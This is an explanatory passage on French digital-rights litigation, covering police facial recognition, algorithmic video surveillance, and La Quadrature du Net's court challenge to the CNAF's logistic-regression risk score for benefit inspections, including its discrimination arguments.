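Outside the trial, towns may not run such software on live footage of public places. Nice had used it to spot cars parked illegally outside schools. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled that the law allows cameras in public places but does not mention algorithms that analyse their images continuously, and so does not permit them. The court's summary, Conseil d’État's *Nice*, adds that no other legislation authorised the system. The CNIL, which Nice had taken to court, won the case, but the ruling also confirmed what LQDN had argued for years.

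The rules for recorded footage are looser. Investigators may analyse it in a criminal case under conditions set out in the code of criminal procedure, as a report to the Assemblée nationale explains. Three official inspectorates found that the police had used BriefCam outside the law between 2015 and 2023, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. Towns have less freedom than investigators. In a case that LQDN and a resident brought against Moirans, near Grenoble, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) found the town's use of BriefCam unlawful.

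Shops also have no authority to use software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft, though LQDN reports that many do. An amendment to legalise this software failed during the final negotiations over the RIPOST law.

French law does not authorise the police to run live facial recognition on street cameras. Under the 2022 ruling, they may search the TAJ by face during a criminal investigation. They may not do so during an ordinary identity check, and an internal police instruction expressly ruled this out in 2022.

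### From identity checks to protests

Since January 2022, the police and gendarmes have been able to search the TAJ by face from their work phones, called NEO. The investigative outlet Disclose reported in March 2026 that officers were doing this in the street. One witness, Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook in Marseille, says in La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) that officers photographed him in April 2025 without needing his papers, saw that he had legal residence and left him alone.

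Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that Disclose counted 375,000 searches in 2019 and nearly a million in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 2,700 a day. It includes lawful searches in criminal investigations, and the number of illegal ones is unknown. But the police's own inspectorate found in 2023 that officers used the TAJ "very frequently" during street checks.

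*Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d'identité* (2026), a guide La Quadrature du Net published with Disclose, explains why the group considers police use of facial recognition during identity checks illegal. Officers may photograph someone to identify them only as a last resort, during a formal procedure and with a prosecutor's or judge's permission. They may consult the TAJ only for a criminal investigation, and each officer needs individual authorisation. A person who objects is still in a weak position, because refusing a photograph during the formal procedure can bring three months in prison and a €3,750 fine.

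The interior minister said in April 2026 that the practice was prohibited and that he had given instructions to stop it. A later investigation, described in a question to the minister on the Assemblée nationale website, cited a video of an officer doing it in Paris on 19 May. Several officers said they had received no recent instruction.

That autumn, protests spread from secondary schools and joined a movement against the cost of living. RTL's *Blocages des lycées* (2026) reported on 6 October that the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, had called for a "firm" criminal response to the violence. By 2 November, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), he had announced that facial recognition would be used to identify participants.

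Whether this is legal depends on whom the police search for. The 2022 ruling covers a search for someone filmed setting fire to a car, but taking part in a protest is not an offence and gives the police no reason to open the TAJ. The boundary is less clear in practice because French law also punishes people who join a group that is preparing violence. Officers could use that offence to justify searching for many people who had done nothing violent themselves.

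A facial recognition search can find only people already in the police file, and many school pupils aren't in it. RTL's *Un "outil pédagogique" transformé en "outil de répression"* (2026) reported that in November police seized sheets of pupils' photographs from three schools in Brest to look for those they suspected of violence. Officers can compare such sheets with footage by eye, but teachers still objected that the police had turned a teaching aid into a tool of repression.

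### The case for a ban

LQDN does not want better rules for facial recognition. It wants France to prohibit the technology altogether, and its argument has four main premises:

1. People cannot leave their face at home, and French law generally forbids them to cover it in public. A network of cameras that recognises faces would therefore amount to a permanent identity check, often without people knowing.
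2. Governments inherit the surveillance tools of their predecessors. The Vichy regime used existing police files and identification methods to find Jews and members of the Resistance. A future government could turn facial recognition against whichever group it chose.
3. The technology would fall hardest on people whom the police already target. France's Defender of Rights found that young men perceived as Black or Arab were four times as likely to face an identity check.
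4. Legal limits do not hold. A phrase in a decree grew into about a million searches a year, and officers ignored an explicit instruction not to search for faces during identity checks.

LQDN concludes that the state should treat facial recognition like human cloning, as too dangerous to regulate case by case. It even opposes voluntary uses such as airport gates and phone unlocking, because they get people used to having their faces scanned.

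The fourth premise has the best evidence. A ban would take the software off officers' phones, which even officers who break rules would find harder to get around than an instruction. The historical premise is less decisive, since it applies equally to identity cards and police files of any kind, and most people accept some of those. The argument is weakest against voluntary uses. A phone that recognises its owner need not send the face to a central database, and LQDN offers little evidence that using such a phone makes people accept police surveillance.

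Félix Tréguer argues more broadly in his book *Technopolice* (2024) that police technology does little to reduce crime and instead increases state violence. He draws on the campaign and on his encounters with police officers, officials and the security industry. Because Tréguer is an activist in the campaign, outside evidence matters. A study that Guillaume Gormand carried out for the gendarmerie's research centre in 2021 offers some support for the claim about crime. It found that camera footage had helped to solve only about 1% of the investigations examined in the Grenoble area. The Vigouroux evaluation also supports Tréguer's doubts about what the software can do. Neither study measured state violence, so his claim about it rests mainly on his own observations and political analysis.

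### The case for regulated use

Supporters of the software point out that cities have far more cameras than people to watch them. An alert can direct an operator to a dangerous crowd or an unattended bag that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A 2023 report to the Assemblée nationale acknowledged that a lack of data made it hard to assess video surveillance, but concluded that its potential was not being fully used. In an amendment on the Assemblée nationale website, supporters of the RIPOST extension also stressed that the extension kept to the original purposes of preventing terrorism and serious harm to people.

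Mayors make a similar argument. Christian Estrosi, who was mayor of Nice when the city tested facial recognition on volunteers at its 2019 carnival, long wanted to use the technology to find terrorism suspects. Nice's later parking system is harder for LQDN to oppose, because it looked for badly parked cars and did not need to recognise anyone. A town might reasonably want such a tool, and the risk to drivers is modest.

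The CNIL takes a position between the two sides. It told towns in 2022 that they could not use VSA for policing without a new law, and it has enforced that view against Nice. But it does not consider all uses equally dangerous, and it wants Parliament to decide which are justified and to attach safeguards to each. Unlike LQDN's blanket opposition, this approach can distinguish a system that counts people in a crowd from one that follows individuals.

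The best argument for regulating facial recognition rather than banning it is that some searches help. If a camera has filmed a murderer whom nobody recognises, a search of the TAJ may produce a name, and a ban would deny investigators that lead. A narrow law could allow such searches for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, and remove facial recognition from officers' phones.

Such a law would meet much of LQDN's objection if the police obeyed it, but the record since 2022 gives little reason to assume they would. The ministry could make a stronger case for regulation by requiring a case number for every search and publishing the totals. It currently cannot show how many of the million searches in 2024 were part of a criminal investigation.

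## The court case against the family benefits fund's risk score

While Technopolice dealt with street surveillance, LQDN was also fighting a system that scores people from their benefit files. The national family benefits fund, the CNAF, works through 101 local offices called CAF, which pay family and housing benefits, the RSA (France's minimum income benefit) and the *prime d'activité* (a top-up for people in low-paid work). The offices paid out €108.6 billion in 2024 and serve 13.8 million households, according to the CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). Much of this money depends on what recipients declare about their income, family and housing, so the offices inspect files for errors and fraud. In the early 2010s, with the CNIL's authorisation, the CNAF began using an algorithm to help choose which files to inspect.

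### From a file to a score

The score estimates the risk that a household has received at least €600 too much over six months. An overpayment may be fraud or an honest mistake, and the model cannot distinguish between them. The CNAF's statisticians build the model by using national surveys of a representative sample of files to find characteristics that are more common in those with large overpayments. The sampling matters because a model trained only on people whom inspectors already suspected would tend to flag similar people.

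The CNAF uses a standard statistical method called logistic regression. If *p* is the estimated probability of a large overpayment, the model calculates:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic of the household, and each *b* is the weight the model gives it. *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of an overpayment, meaning the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. Raising the constant *e* to the power of a weight gives an "odds ratio", which is easier to interpret than the weight itself. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the household's odds, 0.5 halves them and 1 leaves them unchanged.

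The CNAF has used several versions of the model, including ones from 2010, 2014 and 2018. The current one came into use in January 2026. It covers the previous two years and draws on the CNAF's own records and a national database of monthly incomes. It has two parts because the offices finished introducing pre-filled income declarations for the RSA and the *prime d'activité* in March 2025. One part scores the months before that change using 17 variables, and the other scores the months after it using 11. A final program weights and combines the two results. The CNAF expects the first part to disappear around 2027.

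### Two households compared

The table compares two invented households, each with two young children. The odds ratios are for the first part of the 2026 model and come from La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief it filed with 14 other organisations on 30 January 2026. The example assumes that the households are otherwise alike, and that any characteristic that does not raise the score has an odds ratio of 1.

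| Characteristic | Household A | Odds ratio | Household B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Minimum wage | 1.1 | Twice the minimum wage | 0.5 |
| Average benefits per month | €700 | 1.5 | €150 | 1.0 |
| *Prime d'activité* per month | €200 | 1.9 | None | 1.0 |
| Child support | Parents separated, so it may be due | 1.9 | Does not apply | 1.0 |
| All four multiplied | | 6.0 | | 0.5 |

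Household A's odds are about twelve times household B's. If B had a 1% chance of a large overpayment, A's chance would be about 11%. An inspector would then have much better reason to check A than B, but there would still be an 89% chance that A had received no large overpayment.

None of these variables records that A is a single-parent household. But child support mainly concerns separated parents, so the model still raises many single parents' scores. It also raises the scores of people who have moved on or off the RSA. Two or more such changes in two years multiply the odds by 1.3 in the first part of the model and by 1.8 in the second. The CNAF describes this variable as a measure of unstable circumstances.

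### From the score to an inspection

For its 2026 report *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, France's Defender of Rights (the Défenseur des droits) investigated how the offices use the scores. Every month the CNAF sends each office a list of scored files. The highest scores lead to in-person inspections, at the recipient's home or at the office, and lower ones to document checks. For in-person inspections, a manager chooses files from the top of the list by criteria that the CNAF does not monitor. For document checks, staff must inspect every file on the list they draw up, with exceptions such as files they have already inspected. According to the CNAF, the inspectors do not see the scores.

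The CNAF stresses that the algorithm selects less than 1% of its inspections, but most of the 31.5 million it counted in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data. The algorithm selected 6.5% of the 2.5 million in which staff checked documents or met the recipient, and nearly 52% of the 91,000 carried out in person, which are the most intrusive kind.

### How LQDN obtained the code

The CNAF at first refused to release the code. LQDN took the matter to the freedom of information commission, which gave its opinion in December 2022. In March 2023 the CNAF handed over parts of older versions but kept the current one secret. LQDN extracted the variables and odds ratios of the 2010 and 2014 versions and later submitted them to the court.

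La Quadrature du Net concluded that the algorithm targeted the poorest recipients. In a statement on the lawsuit, it listed low income, unemployment, the RSA and disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. The published variables of the 2026 model do not name any disability benefit, though they include whether a guardian manages the file.

In December 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, in which the journalists Manon Romain, Adrien Senecat and three colleagues explained how they had investigated the system. LQDN and its allies submitted the piece as evidence.

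### The lawsuit

In 2024 LQDN and 14 other organisations asked the CNAF's director to stop using the algorithm. The director did not reply, which under French law amounted to a refusal on 16 September (application translated by Amnesty International, 2024). On 15 October the organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal (case no. 498440). The group included Amnesty's French branch, the LDH, the disability organisation APF France handicap, the migrants' rights group Gisti and a national movement of unemployed people. LQDN had called for this kind of alliance in its strategic review seven years earlier.

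Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, among them the trade union CGT, a movement of single mothers, and the digital rights groups EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. LQDN calls them plaintiffs, but the brief lists them as interveners, who support a case that others have brought. Bastien Le Querrec of LQDN said such a broad European coalition showed that the Conseil d'État should refer the case to the CJEU, whose answer would apply across the EU.

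The Conseil d'État planned to close written arguments at the end of January, and LQDN expected a public hearing in the spring. The case was still pending when the Défenseur des droits completed its report in April 2026. It is unclear whether the court has since held the hearing or ruled.

### Is a score a decision?

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. LQDN argues that calculating the CNAF's score is also such a decision because the score largely determines whom the offices inspect.

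The CNAF replies that the score is only an aid. A member of staff decides whether to open an inspection, and may consider other information and practical matters such as the route of the day's home visits. In response, LQDN cites minutes from November 2025 in which the CNAF's own ethics committee observed that offices inspected the top 1% of files "almost exhaustively", because their lists put the highest scores first.

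LQDN adds that if the score had no significant effect on inspections, it would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful. This goes too far, since a score can usefully narrow a choice without determining it. LQDN's main argument is more convincing for document checks, where staff must work through the whole list, than for in-person inspections, where a manager still chooses.

### The scale of the data processing

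Every month the CNAF processes data on more than 32 million people to calculate over 13 million scores. In 2021 those scores led to 254,158 inspections, affecting about 1.9% of households. LQDN considers this disproportionate, as it did the intelligence services' black boxes. It also argues that the CNAF's own statistics show the algorithm is less effective than other ways of choosing files. The CNAF disputes this, and LQDN answers that the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the organisation processing the data.

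This case differs from the black boxes because the CNAF already needs most of this information to calculate benefits, and it has a duty to pay the right amount. The dispute is about whether it may also use the information to rank every household by risk.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

French law prohibits discrimination in social protection on grounds that include sex, family situation and economic vulnerability. Discrimination is direct if the protected characteristic itself leads to worse treatment, and indirect if an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

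As evidence of direct discrimination, LQDN cites the 2026 model's odds ratios, which show that it raises the score of households with a child over 19, a partner who doesn't work or a high level of benefits. The CNAF answers that it cannot calculate benefits without information about people's families and incomes. LQDN accepts this but says that using the information to calculate a payment harms nobody, whereas using it to choose whom to inspect exposes some people to worse treatment. This distinction is sound, because an inspection can take time, cause anxiety and involve questions about a person's private life, even if it finds nothing wrong. In another brief, published by the social workers' association ANAS, the plaintiffs also argued that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination based on sex.

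The main evidence of indirect discrimination comes from the CNAF itself. In October 2025 its statistics department compared the 5% of recipients with the highest scores with recipients as a whole, using both the 2018 model and its replacement. The CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, on which some of the plaintiffs sit, and they submitted it to the court that December. As LQDN summarises it, these groups were over-represented among the highest scores under both models:

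- single parents, and especially single women with children;
- households in which the recipient or their partner was unemployed;
- households with an income no higher than the minimum wage;
- people receiving the RSA, housing benefit or the allowance for disabled children;
- couples with at least one foreign partner, and households in which the recipient or their partner came from outside the EU.

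LQDN describes the study as an acknowledgement of the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. The study may be weak because it covers people with high scores, not the smaller number whom the offices inspected. LQDN replies that the top 5% must include almost everyone inspected because of a score, and that such differences are unlikely to vanish within that group. LQDN is probably right, and the study covered all recipients in 2024, so a badly chosen sample cannot explain the result. But the over-representation may still be lawful if the CNAF can show that it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

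### The CNAF's defence

The CNAF says it designed the 2026 model to reduce the risk of discrimination. It excluded nationality, gender, address and place of residence. It also left out records of earlier inspections and disputes, and data on people's behaviour, such as how often they log in to their online accounts. It chose logistic regression because anyone can see how much each variable affects the score. Its ethics committee, which first met in March 2025, includes representatives of benefit recipients and outside experts in law and technology.

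On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the model's code, variables and weights. By April it had also published the variables of the 2018 version, which LQDN was still requesting at the end of January. LQDN welcomed the new openness but said that transparency alone was not enough.

The CNAF considers it inevitable that the model takes people's economic situation into account. It acknowledged to the court that, because of how the model is built, it targets low-income households more than better-off ones, though it targets those with no income less. It added that other methods, such as inspecting the households that receive the largest payments, would also affect some groups more than others. It also says that inspections can reveal money owed to recipients.

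Much of this is reasonable. People whose incomes change often have more to declare and more chances to make a mistake, so even a well-designed model would probably give them higher scores. Finding an overpayment early also keeps the recipient's debt from growing. And the Défenseur des droits recognises that leaving the choice entirely to staff could let in their own prejudices.

Although the model excludes gender and nationality, single women and people from outside the EU are still over-represented among the highest scores because other variables, such as benefits and child support, are linked to their circumstances. The results also depend on the decision to look for overpayments. A model built to find people whom the CNAF had underpaid might rank households quite differently.

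The Défenseur des droits sent the court observations in October 2025. LQDN says they confirmed serious discrimination, but the Défenseur will not publish them until the court has ruled. The Défenseur left the CNAF's score out of the discrimination analysis in its report, but that analysis includes a test intended for all such algorithms. Under this test, variables that describe a stable condition, such as family situation, need stricter justification than changes that could themselves cause an overpayment.

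By that test, the CNAF has a better case for including moves on and off the RSA in the score than for including having a partner who does not work. It could strengthen its defence by publishing how many large overpayments are found by checks selected by the model compared with random checks, and how many would be missed without the most contested variables. Its national surveys should already contain much of the data for this.

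### Other scores and police requests

Several other public bodies have similar systems. The farm workers' fund scores its family benefit files much as the CNAF does. The national health insurer scores people whose low incomes entitle them to free or subsidised top-up cover. It begins each inspection by asking the banks for a year of statements for everyone in the household, but finds anomalies in only about 8% of cases. The pension fund ranks files using rules written by its own experts. The Défenseur found that none of these three bodies could show which groups its algorithm targeted most. In 2023 the employment service, France Travail, stopped using an algorithm meant to detect fictitious jobs because it was rarely right. It is phasing out another used to detect undeclared work.

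In November 2026, LQDN extended its work on benefit inspections beyond scoring by announcing a lawsuit over the exchange of information between the police and welfare bodies through local anti-fraud committees (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). LQDN says that the police trigger several thousand CAF inspections a year in this way and need only suspect that someone is receiving benefits illegally. A former CAF inspector told LQDN that colleagues commonly called their police contacts to ask what the files held on a person they were inspecting. LQDN is challenging the agreements that govern these exchanges and the legislation behind them.
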